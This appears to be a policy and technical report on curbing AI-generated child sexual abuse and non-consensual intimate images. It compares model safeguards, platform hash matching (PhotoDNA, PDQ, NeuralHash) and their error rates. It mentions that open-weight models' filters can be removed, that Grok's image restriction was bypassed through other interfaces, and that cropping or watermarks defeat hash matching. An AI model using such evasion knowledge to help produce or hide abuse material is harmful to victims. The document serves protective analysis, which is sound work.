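# Stopping generative misuse at the model or at the platform: hash matching, detection and built-in safeguards compared

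## Where generated abuse material can be stopped

Generative AI models produce images, video, sound and text from a written instruction, a photograph or both. Some people use them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or sexual pictures of people who never agreed to appear in them. Such pictures are usually called non-consensual intimate images (NCII), a term that also covers private photographs shared against the subject's wishes. Terrorist propaganda is the third main concern.

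There are two broad ways to intervene. A model-level safeguard limits what a model can or will produce. The developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter alongside it. A distribution control acts on content after someone has made it, when people upload, share or search for it.

The reach of a model-level safeguard depends on how the developer releases the model. Users can access a hosted model only through its operator's service, so each request passes through the operator's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers.

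For distribution controls, the important distinction is between known and new material. Known material is content that a hotline or platform has already found, assessed and entered in a database. Platforms recognise it by hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints in the database. Everything else is new material, including a picture that a model has just generated. Hash matching can fail by treating an innocent item as harmful (a false match) or by letting through a harmful item that it should have matched (a missed match). A new image passes the check because the database holds nothing for it to match, so it counts as neither error. Detecting new material requires a classifier, a program trained to judge what a picture shows without an earlier copy for comparison.

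Generated abuse material can involve real children. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) count both wholly synthetic pictures and photographs of real children edited with AI as AI CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting line for child exploitation, says in its *2025 CyberTipline Report* that it has identified more than 275 victims of such material.

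### From developer to viewer

Suppose a teenager uses a "nudify" app to make a fake nude from a classmate's yearbook photograph, then posts it. Under the definition that Ó Ciardha and colleagues use, a sexually explicit picture of this kind is both CSAM and NCII. Making and posting it involved the services of many companies.

The developer of the underlying model has the first chance to stop abuse material. It can see the training data and test what the model produces, but it doesn't yet know anything about the users. Its most obvious task is to keep abuse images out of the data, and developers have not always succeeded. LAION-5B, a widely used set of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that even without such images, a model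 may be able to combine what it has learned about children's appearance from harmless pictures with what it has learned about sex from adult ones.

A developer that hosts its own model can see the prompt, the uploaded photograph, the finished picture and the account behind them, so it can refuse the request, block the output, close the account and report the user. According to a Wired estimate cited in MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, OpenAI reported to NCMEC about 80 times as often in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. The increase may reflect more users or closer monitoring as well as more abuse. A publisher of open weights can't make such reports about copies running on other people's computers, because it can't see what they generate.

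An operator that hosts a model can act against misuse, but it might not. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs, and the pictures appeared in the comments on X. On 9 January X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same image generation through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). When several interfaces use the same model, restricting one leaves the others open.

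Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with the model after downloading it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that no central authority can then restrict how anyone uses the model, and users can switch off built-in filters with minor changes to the code. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds CSAM online and has it removed, monitors the forums where offenders discuss their methods. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as the tool of choice for making AI CSAM, because they run locally, accept any prompt and have no moderation. Some dark web forums ban members who try to use cloud services for this, since members fear that an operator could trace them. Avoiding those services means accepting lower quality. The IWF cites an estimate that open models trail commercial ones by several months, and a warning that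 the gap is narrowing.

A model-sharing site, where people publish altered models and small add-ons, often stands between the developer and the user. The site's operators can see the files and the uploader's description of them, and can take the files down, but they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The next place to stop abuse material is the app. Its operator can see both the yearbook photograph and the nude, but a nudify app exists to turn one into the other, so outsiders have to look to the firms the app depends on. Those firms deal with the app as a customer and seldom see its pictures. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google supplied the sign-in for 53. App stores, advertising platforms and payment companies have similar leverage. Apple and Google removed dozens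 of nudify apps after press coverage in 2026. In May 2025 the best-known site for deepfake pornography, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down after a critical service provider, which it did not name, cut it off. It is harder to put pressure on the developer of the model behind a nudify app, because these services say that they use generative AI but not which model. Ding and colleagues conclude that nobody outside knows exactly which developers' models produce the pictures.

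Only the user is certain to know that abuse material is being made. When everything runs on the user's own computer, no company sees anything, which leaves only the criminal law. Of the 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, the great majority address individuals who create, solicit or spread the images, and only five explicitly address technology companies.

A content platform can first intervene when the teenager posts the picture. It can see the upload and the account, and compare the file with lists of known material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, all of which had joined voluntarily. A nude generated that afternoon won't be on any list, so the platform must recognise it with a classifier or wait for a complaint. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal rules took effect in May 2026, gives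 platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. If the teenager instead sends the picture over an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read the message, so the company can't inspect the picture on its servers.

Viewers and the person depicted can both report an image, and their reports turn new material into known material. NCMEC's free service, also called Take It Down, makes a fingerprint of an image that shows someone under 18 and passes the fingerprint to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos, an unstated share of which were AI-generated. Search engines affect how many people see such material. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states urged Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from deepfake NCII and the tools that make it.

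### How much there is, and what the figures count

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2026 figure covers only still images. The latest full-year count for video is from 2025, when the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65 per cent of them in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

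These figures count individual images and videos. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 491 reports of realistic AI-generated CSAM containing 8,029 items, so one large collection can change the total substantially. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images fall under a different UK law, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 82 of them separately. The same page gives 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. By that estimate, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply, and the 2026 figure is a recovery as well as a record pace. The IWF's analysts noticed people moving from stills to video as open video models became available. But the IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor guide to how much material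 exists.

Counts of AI-generated abuse material are probably too low. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), IWF staff label an item as AI-generated when they see obvious mistakes in it or when the victim says so. Obvious mistakes are getting rarer. The IWF says its experts can sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. A flawless picture of an unknown child may therefore be counted as a photograph. The counts also omit material that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks.

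The numbers in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* are far larger, with 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from a single company checking its training data, so the figures don't show that generated abuse images rose twentyfold in a year.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services: suspected CSAM found in training data | 1.1 million |
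| Other CSAM found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |

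Amazon scanned the data for its models against a database of known abuse material. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites Bloomberg's finding that all 380,000 of the company's reports in the first half of 2025 were matches with known material and showed real victims. Amazon itself said that none concerned AI-generated images. For several months, the press and the public had taken the half-year total of 485,000 reports as a measure of AI-made abuse. The reporting form made this mistake easy because, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains, it has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which a company may tick for an old photograph in a training set, a new synthetic image or a text prompt. Amazon's reports were also of little use to the police because they contained nothing that could lead to an offender or a victim. NCMEC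 says that the company's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

Without Amazon, the categories in the table add up to about 330,000 reports, still roughly five times the total for 2024. Some 182,000 of them concern people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, and the largest group by far consists of users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. A hosted service can check such an upload against a list of known material before the model processes it, so hash matching is also useful at the point of creation.

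NCMEC staff also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, whereas the companies that submitted files flagged only about 11,000. Platforms evidently either do not notice that most of this material is synthetic or do not say so. The 158,000 files are few compared with the 61.8 million that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 alone. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos sent that year were unique, so recirculated files, which hash matching is designed to detect, still make up a large part of the load.

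None of these sources gives a comparable count of AI-generated non-consensual intimate images of adults. The figures that Ding and colleagues collect measure tools and single episodes. Grok at its peak produced more than 6,700 images an hour. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photograph. Together they had 705 million downloads, though downloads don't show how people used the apps. The UK has a narrower count for children. The Report Remove service, through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these include ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

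The reports to NCMEC describe many users who upload abuse files to services that can see and report them, while the IWF's forum observations describe others who have taken care not to depend on any service. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF urges the European Union both to prevent generation and to preserve detection. But a measure that stops a teenager with a nudify app may do nothing about a forum member with a private model, and a fingerprint list may not help with a picture made today, even if it blocks old photographs. Each kind of control should therefore be judged by which harms it prevents, which users it works against, what drawbacks it has, and how long it stays effective.

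## How image fingerprints recognise known material

Hash matching is probably the most widely used way to stop known images and videos from spreading. The fingerprints are short codes called hashes, and services use two kinds. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash changes very little as long as the picture looks nearly the same.

### Exact copies and near copies

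A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. MD5, an old but still common example, produces 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) shows how sensitive the code is to small changes. The MD5 code for the paper's title begins with 7b2cc72c. With a lowercase "a" as the first letter, the code begins with 6df033f2, and the rest of it is different too. Changing a single pixel in an image file has the same effect.

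Two different files almost never share such a code by accident, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. But if the codes differ, the service can't tell whether the files differ by one pixel or have nothing in common. This is a serious limitation because sharing often changes files. Apps compress and resize pictures, and people add captions or save them in another format.

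In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. People had refilmed, edited and spliced the footage. Farid points out that a cryptographic hash would have caught only exact copies of files already on the list.

Whenever software fails to recognise an altered copy of known material on a seized device, a police investigator has to look at the abuse again. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) estimate that Australian law enforcement has hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year, and they call that estimate conservative.

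### From picture to code

Most perceptual hash functions shrink and standardise the picture, measure some of its features, then reduce the measurements to a short code. PDQ, a function for still images that Facebook announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), is a convenient example because anyone can read its source code.

*Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes how PDQ computes an image's fingerprint. PDQ first reduces the picture to brightness alone and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the small picture as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves describe fine texture. PDQ keeps 256 values for the slow waves and discards the rest. Compression mainly affects fine texture,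 so it has little effect on the values that remain. Finally, PDQ finds the median of the 256 values and writes a 1 for each value above it and a 0 for each of the others.

This simplified example shows the last step on a picture with only 16 squares. It leaves out the waves and uses brightness directly, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The bit for each square is in brackets.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
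|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 (1) | 180 (1) | 60 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Row 2 | 190 (1) | 90 (0) | 50 (0) | 130 (1) |
| Row 3 | 120 (1) | 110 (1) | 70 (0) | 140 (1) |
| Row 4 | 30 (0) | 160 (1) | 80 (0) | 20 (0) |

The two middle values are 90 and 110, so the median is 100. Squares brighter than 100 get a 1 and the rest get a 0, which gives the code 1100 1001 1101 0100.

If someone brightens the whole picture by 30, every square and the median rise by 30. Each square stays on the same side of the median, so the code is unchanged and the number of differing bits is 0.

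Suppose someone pastes a white logo over the bottom right corner of the original, which raises that square from 20 to 220. Its bit changes from 0 to 1. The median also rises to 115, so the square with a value of 110 is now below it and its bit changes from 1 to 0. The new code is 1100 1001 1001 0101, which differs from the old one in 2 of the 16 bits. An unrelated picture would differ in about 8, because each bit would have an even chance of matching.

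The two bits changed together because a median splits the squares into equal halves, so when one bit becomes 1, another must become 0. PDQ's codes have the same property. When Dalins and colleagues compared edited images with their originals, nearly all the distances were even.

### Distances and thresholds

The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. It suits codes that consist of bits, but some hash functions produce a list of larger numbers instead. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for finding CSAM, produces 144 numbers between 0 and 255. There are two common ways to compare such lists:

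- The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences: L1(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|.
- The L2 or Euclidean distance squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root: L2(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).

For the lists (10, 20, 30) and (13, 16, 30), the differences are 3, 4 and 0, so the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is 5. The L2 distance squares each difference, so one large difference adds more to it than several small ones with the same total.

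The threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) cites earlier recommended thresholds for PhotoDNA of 1,800 in L1 distance and 150 to 175 in L2 distance. Microsoft has not published which measure or threshold it uses.

PDQ's developers recommend treating two images as a match when their codes differ in no more than about 30 of 256 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared 50 million pairs of different photographs from Flickr. On average, the PDQ codes differed in 128 bits, half the total, with a standard deviation of about 8. A threshold of 30 is about twelve standard deviations below that average, so accidental matches would almost never happen if the bits behaved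 like coin tosses. Real photographs are less random than that, and the closest pair in the sample differed in only 10 bits. That pair may have been two versions of one picture, however, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates.

Raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also wrongly matches more innocent pictures. *MONET* (2026) illustrates the first effect. It describes using pHash, an older 64-bit function that inspired PDQ, to remove more than 21 million duplicates from a large open collection of captioned images. At a threshold of 2, the groups of matching images contained copies that looked identical and differed only in compression or a few pixels. At a threshold of 4, they also included versions with slightly different resolution or colour.

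The right balance depends on what happens after a match and how many images the service handles. A service that deletes pictures automatically has more reason to avoid false matches than one that sends them to a reviewer. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 untenable for a platform that receives billions of uploads a day.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), an explainer from the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides hash functions into those that cut the picture into squares, those that turn it into waves and those that use machine learning. The best-known functions for still images include one of each type.

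| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and year | Microsoft and Dartmouth College, 2009 | Facebook, released 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
| Picture shrunk to | 26 × 26 pixels, greyscale | 64 × 64 pixels, greyscale | 360 × 360 pixels, colour |
| Features | Changes in brightness within 36 squares | Slow wave patterns | Chosen by a neural network |
| Length of code | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
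| Specification | Unpublished | Open source | Partly published; others extracted the model |

More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA. Microsoft has never published the full method, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public descriptions. The program divides its small greyscale picture into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers that measure how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, which gives 144 numbers of 8 bits each. PhotoDNA therefore records edges more than brightness, and in one of Steinebach's tests a simple shape and a paler version of it had identical codes.

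PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code is less distinctive than its length suggests because its values aren't spread evenly across their range. Over 160,000 photographs, Steinebach found an average value of 64, whereas an even spread from 0 to 255 would average 127.5. Low values were common, and neighbouring photographs in a series often had similar codes. The code also takes more storage than a 256-bit one, and calculating the distance between two codes takes more arithmetic than counting differing bits.

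NeuralHash replaces the hand-designed features with a neural network. Apple trained the network to give similar descriptions to pictures that look alike, and a final step condenses each description to 96 bits. NeuralHash is still a way of finding copies, because the network has not learned what abuse looks like. Apple planned to run it on users' devices to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still present on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

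Neural hashes have improved since Apple's NeuralHash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) introduces DinoHash, whose codes survived ordinary changes to images significantly better than NeuralHash's in a test on a million images. DinoHash's developers could not say why, because Apple has not published enough about NeuralHash's design.

Because PDQ is open, outsiders can test and improve it, but people who want to avoid detection can also study it. PhotoDNA is secret, which makes it harder to study, but researchers have been running leaked copies for years.

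Replacing an established hash function is difficult because its codes can't be converted into those of another. Ofcom notes that a database's operator would have to recompute the codes from the original images, which it may not have kept or may not be allowed to keep. This may help explain why a design from 2009 is still so common.

### Ordinary edits

The most realistic tests of PDQ used police evidence. Dalins and colleagues took 225,887 images that officers had classified as child exploitation material in ten Australian investigations, edited them automatically and compared the new codes with the old. Converting an image to another file format left the code unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases, and 99.96 per cent of the converted images stayed within 30 bits of the original. Thumbnails 256 pixels long also matched almost every time, but the smallest ones had too little detail left.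 Adding a short piece of text usually changed fewer than 20 bits. Adding a large opaque logo, which Dalins and colleagues regard as an extreme case, pushed just over half the images past the threshold.

McKeown and Buchanan applied a similar set of edits to 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared several hash functions. The table gives the average share of bits that changed.

| Edit | NeuralHash | PDQ | pHash |
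|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Enlargement to 150 per cent | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Small thumbnail made by Windows | 8.1% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Small watermark | 5.5% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| For comparison: an unrelated photograph | 49.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% |

PDQ's threshold of 30 bits is 11.7 per cent of its code. Compression uses very little of that allowance, whereas a small watermark uses most of it on average. Results for watermarks also varied widely, so a sizeable minority of watermarked pictures probably fell outside the threshold.

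The NeuralHash results show why near matches matter. Compression changed less than one bit of the code on average, but only 49 per cent of the compressed pictures kept exactly the same code. A system that accepted only identical codes would have missed the other 51 per cent.

PhotoDNA is just as tolerant of compression. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a deliberately difficult set. At an L2 threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched 98.8 per cent of lightly compressed copies and almost exactly the same share of heavily compressed ones. Resizing made hardly any difference either. PhotoDNA shrinks every picture to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes most of the detail that compression would have affected.

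PhotoDNA does much worse on cropping, although descriptions of it often list resistance to cropping among its strengths. When someone trims the edge of a picture, the remaining part fills the whole grid, so each square covers a slightly different area and most of the numbers change. In Steinebach's tests, the share of cropped copies that matched fell steeply as the crop grew. A higher threshold recovered some of the missed copies but also matched more pairs of different photographs. PDQ has the same weakness. NeuralHash's codes changed far less when McKeown and Buchanan cropped their pictures, which suggests that a trained network can learn to compensate for a shift that a fixed grid can't.

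Rotating or mirroring a picture also moves its contents to different squares. A service can allow for this by computing extra codes for rotated and mirrored versions of each picture. Dalins and colleagues warn that the extra codes slow the search and give innocent pictures more chances to match. Microsoft announced a version of PhotoDNA in 2023 that handles both rotation and mirroring.

In all these experiments, the researchers made one change at a time to a known original. Copies in circulation may have passed through several apps and been edited by several people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found many more missed matches than Steinebach did when they tested PhotoDNA on near-duplicate photographs of celebrities, some of which differed in colour filter or slightly in pose.

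### Video

A video is a series of pictures, so the simplest approach is to compute a code for each frame. A three-minute video at 30 frames a second has 5,400 frames. Taking one frame a second reduces that to 180, with little loss because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical. PhotoDNA for Video, from 2018, computes codes for a selection of frames. vPDQ, which Meta publishes alongside PDQ, matches two videos if enough of their frames are similar.

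Farid describes a refinement that looks for the longest run of matching frames between two videos, which can find a short clip inside a compilation that a comparison of whole videos might miss. Whoever builds the database must leave out black frames and stock opening credits, or unrelated videos will match on them.

Facebook's TMK+PDQF produces a single code for the entire video. It converts the video to 15 frames a second, computes PDQ's 256 values for each frame without reducing them to bits, and averages these values over time. The first kilobyte of the result is a plain average of all the frames. A further 256 kilobytes contain averages with weights that vary over time, so they also reflect the order of events. The program compares the plain averages first and goes on to the longer part only if their similarity reaches 0.7. The similarity of the longer part must also reach 0.7 for the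 videos to match.

Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos from the same police investigations. It reliably recognised copies with a different file format, picture size or compression level. Edits to the framing or timing lowered the scores much more.

Researchers can also use video hashes to check how well a platform enforces its rules. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, developed eGlyph, a hash function for audio, images and video. Over twelve weeks in 2018, the group compared the results of YouTube searches with 229 known videos from the terrorist group Islamic State. Farid reports that it found 1,348 uploads of these videos from 278 accounts, with 163,391 views in total. YouTube had already judged that the 229 originals broke its rules.

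### Speed and privacy

A service needs to compute each upload's code only once. In tests by Dalins and colleagues on a laptop, PDQ took about 0.08 seconds for most images without optimisation, compared with 0.02 seconds for MD5. Ten million PDQ codes take up 320 megabytes, and ten million PhotoDNA codes take up about 1.4 gigabytes, so either list fits in the memory of an ordinary computer.

Comparing an upload with every code on the list would take longer as the list grew. Services can instead arrange the codes in a tree, so that each comparison rules out a large part of the list. In the ideal case Farid describes, doubling the list adds only one comparison, so a list of ten million codes would require about 24 comparisons per upload.

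A platform can compare a picture's code with a list without anyone looking at the picture. Most users' pictures never match, so no employee needs to see them. The organisation that assessed the original abuse image can share the image's code without sending the image itself, so platforms can search for illegal material without possessing a reference copy.

This privacy has limits. Because hash functions make mistakes, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people review possible matches, so a reviewer may see an innocent picture that happened to match. Ofcom also reports that researchers have used machine learning to produce rough reconstructions of pictures from their codes. Steinebach notes that it is unclear how much of such a reconstruction comes from the code and how much from the pictures used to train the program. Hash matching works on any subject matter, and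 Steinebach warns that someone could repurpose a system for finding CSAM just by replacing the database.

### New pictures

Perceptual hashes compare the overall appearance of pictures and don't identify the people or objects in them. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Similarly, the hash of one abuse image can help to find copies of that image but is little use for finding a different picture of the same child.

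Like that of any other unrelated picture, the code of a newly generated picture usually differs from almost every stored code in about half the bits. A threshold high enough to match the new picture would also match people's holiday photographs. However, a picture made by lightly altering a known one may keep enough of the original's layout to match.

Once someone has reported a fake nude made from a classmate's yearbook photograph and its hash is in a database, platforms can recognise copies of it as easily as copies of a real photograph. A hash function works on pixels, whatever produced them, and the million images in the DinoHash test were AI-generated. But the app that made the fake can make another from the same photograph within seconds. If the pose and background are different, the new image will have a different hash, and someone will have to report it too.

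## False matches and missed matches at scale

The best-known error rate for hash matching is one false match in 50 billion. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives this rate for PhotoDNA as an estimate made "on the basis of testing". It cites only written testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. That testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), gives an "expected error rate" of approximately 1 in 50 billion but describes no test.

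The rate of one in 50 billion predates the testimony and began as a design target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote four requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wrote down in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The tool had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly label no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99 per cent of abuse images, and extract no identifiable content. In *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), a SafeToNet Foundation podcast, the interviewer said that these terms were "set up to fail". Farid agreed that any one of them would have been impossible to meet at the time "and even today", although he thought the companies had been working on the wrong problem.

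Published claims about PhotoDNA's false match rate differ by a factor of 1,000. The Washington Times (2010) quoted Farid as saying that the rate was less than 1 in 1 billion and that PhotoDNA detected about 98 per cent of copies. ICMEC, an international child protection charity, gives 1 in 10 billion in *PhotoDNA*. Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than 1 in 1 trillion and suspects that it mixes test results with mathematical assumptions. It is also unclear whether these rates apply to a single comparison between two pictures or to a whole upload, which a platform compares with millions of stored fingerprints.

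### A test on 200,000 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and compared every picture with every other. They chose faces because they often appear in abuse images and are common in the photos on people's phones. They did not alter the pictures for this test. At least 4,629 images were duplicates or near-duplicates of others in the set, so a reliable hash function should match them. They counted a match as false if the two pictures looked different.

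| | L2 threshold 150 | L2 threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False pairs | 1 | 32 |
| True matches missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Images hashed before the first false match | about 131,000 | about 25,000 |

Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 recovered about a quarter of the missed matches but multiplied the number of false matches by 32. Every service that uses perceptual hashes faces this trade-off between missing copies of a victim's picture and putting innocent people under suspicion. Even at 175, PhotoDNA's detection rate on these faces fell well short of the 99 per cent its developers specified in 2008.

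Steinebach's results on cheerleader photographs were much better, with few missed matches and no false ones at either threshold. The lack of false matches is consistent with the CelebA result, because his 2,000 photographs make about 2 million pairs, whereas CelebA makes about 20 billion. If 32 pairs in 20 billion match falsely, a test of 2 million pairs will almost certainly produce no false matches. Steinebach called his tests minimal compared with practical use, and expected that a system checking billions of images a day might need a lower threshold.

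The studies also differ in what they count as a missed match. Steinebach tested only edited copies, but some of the similar pictures in CelebA show slightly different poses. A system for finding copies doesn't have to match two photographs taken a moment apart, so the 24.1 per cent figure probably overstates how many ordinary re-uploads PhotoDNA misses.

Apple's NeuralHash produced 12 false pairs on the same faces. It missed 64.7 per cent of the true matches when only identical codes counted. Apple's design also allowed for near matches, which would have reduced the misses but added false matches. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel blurred the pictures heavily, the number of false pairs rose to 270. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results. After discussions with Microsoft, the two researchers confirmed that the PhotoDNA results were accurate for the version now in use.

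Neither function produced any false matches on photographs without people. Faces are harder because they resemble one another, with eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same places. In a good code, each bit should be 1 for about half of all pictures. On faces, 30 of NeuralHash's 96 bits were 1 in fewer than 35 per cent or more than 65 per cent of cases, while no bits were this skewed on pictures without people. Many bits also tended to change together on faces, so the codes fell within a small part of the available range.

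### From pairs of pictures to a platform's uploads

To estimate what would happen in larger collections, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated PhotoDNA's effective length. This is the length of an ideal code that would produce the same number of false matches. In an ideal code, every bit behaves like a separate coin toss, so two unrelated pictures have the same n-bit code with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. If a set contains N different pictures and q of them are involved in a false match, the effective length n′ is approximately:

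n′ ≈ log₂(N² ÷ q)

With duplicates removed, N is 197,970. At a threshold of 150, there is one false pair, so q is 2 and N² ÷ q is about 19.6 billion, or 2^34.2. At a threshold of 175, false pairs involve 64 pictures, so N² ÷ q is about 612 million, or 2^29.2. On faces, PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code therefore distinguishes pictures about as well as an ideal code of 34 bits at a threshold of 150, or 29 bits at 175.

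At the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA made one false match in about 20 billion comparisons. If the true rate were one in 50 billion, a test of this size would still find at least one false match about a third of the time, so that figure is plausible as a rate per comparison, even for faces. But the 2008 requirement was for a rate per image, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read it that way when they conclude that PhotoDNA misses it by many orders of magnitude.

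An upload can match any fingerprint on the list. If the list contains D fingerprints, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is approximately D ÷ 2^n′, as long as the result is small. NCMEC's shared list has more than 12 million entries, so 10 million is a realistic size:

- Threshold 150: 10⁷ ÷ 2^34.2 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, which is one upload in about 2,000.
- Threshold 175: 10⁷ ÷ 2^29.2 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 per cent, which is one upload in about 60.

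Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel publish the same percentages in a slightly different form, as the share of images in a set of 10 million that would falsely match another image in the set. For a set of 100 million at the stricter threshold, they estimate 0.51 per cent. A platform compares uploads with its list rather than with one another, so this estimate is not the error rate of a platform that receives 100 million uploads. The risk of a false match for each upload depends on the length of the list, and multiplying that risk by the number of uploads gives the expected number of false matches.

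In his testimony, Farid said that Facebook received about one billion uploads a day. The table applies the estimates to that number of uploads, of which 2,700 are assumed to be known abuse images. Microsoft reported finding the same proportion among the items it scanned in 2024.

| One billion uploads, 10 million fingerprints | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images caught | about 2,050 | about 2,220 |
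| Known abuse images missed | about 650 | about 480 |
| Innocent images matched | about 507,000 | about 16 million |
| Matches that are correct | 1 in about 250 | 1 in about 7,300 |

Almost all the matches would be false even at the stricter threshold, because innocent uploads outnumber known abuse images by hundreds of thousands to one. A service would therefore have to look at each matched picture before acting on it. The looser threshold would catch another 170 abuse images a day but would also add more than 15 million false matches.

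### What companies report

Companies that scan private messages in the EU must publish some of their error figures, and these suggest that matching works far better in practice than the table implies. Google's are the most useful because they count matches before anyone reviews them. The European Commission reports that Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items in 2024 and that reviewers rejected 10 of them, or 0.54 per cent. In 2023 they rejected 18 of 1,576. If one innocent upload in 2,000 matched, 10 false matches would mean that Google had scanned only 20,000 innocent uploads. Google doesn't give the number it scanned, but it was surely much larger.

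LinkedIn scanned more than 22 million images from the EU in 2024 and identified one as CSAM. At a false-match rate of 0.05 per cent, the scan would have produced about 11,000 false matches. LinkedIn's figures don't rule this out, since reviewers could have rejected the false matches before anyone took action, but a company seems unlikely to keep using a tool with such results.

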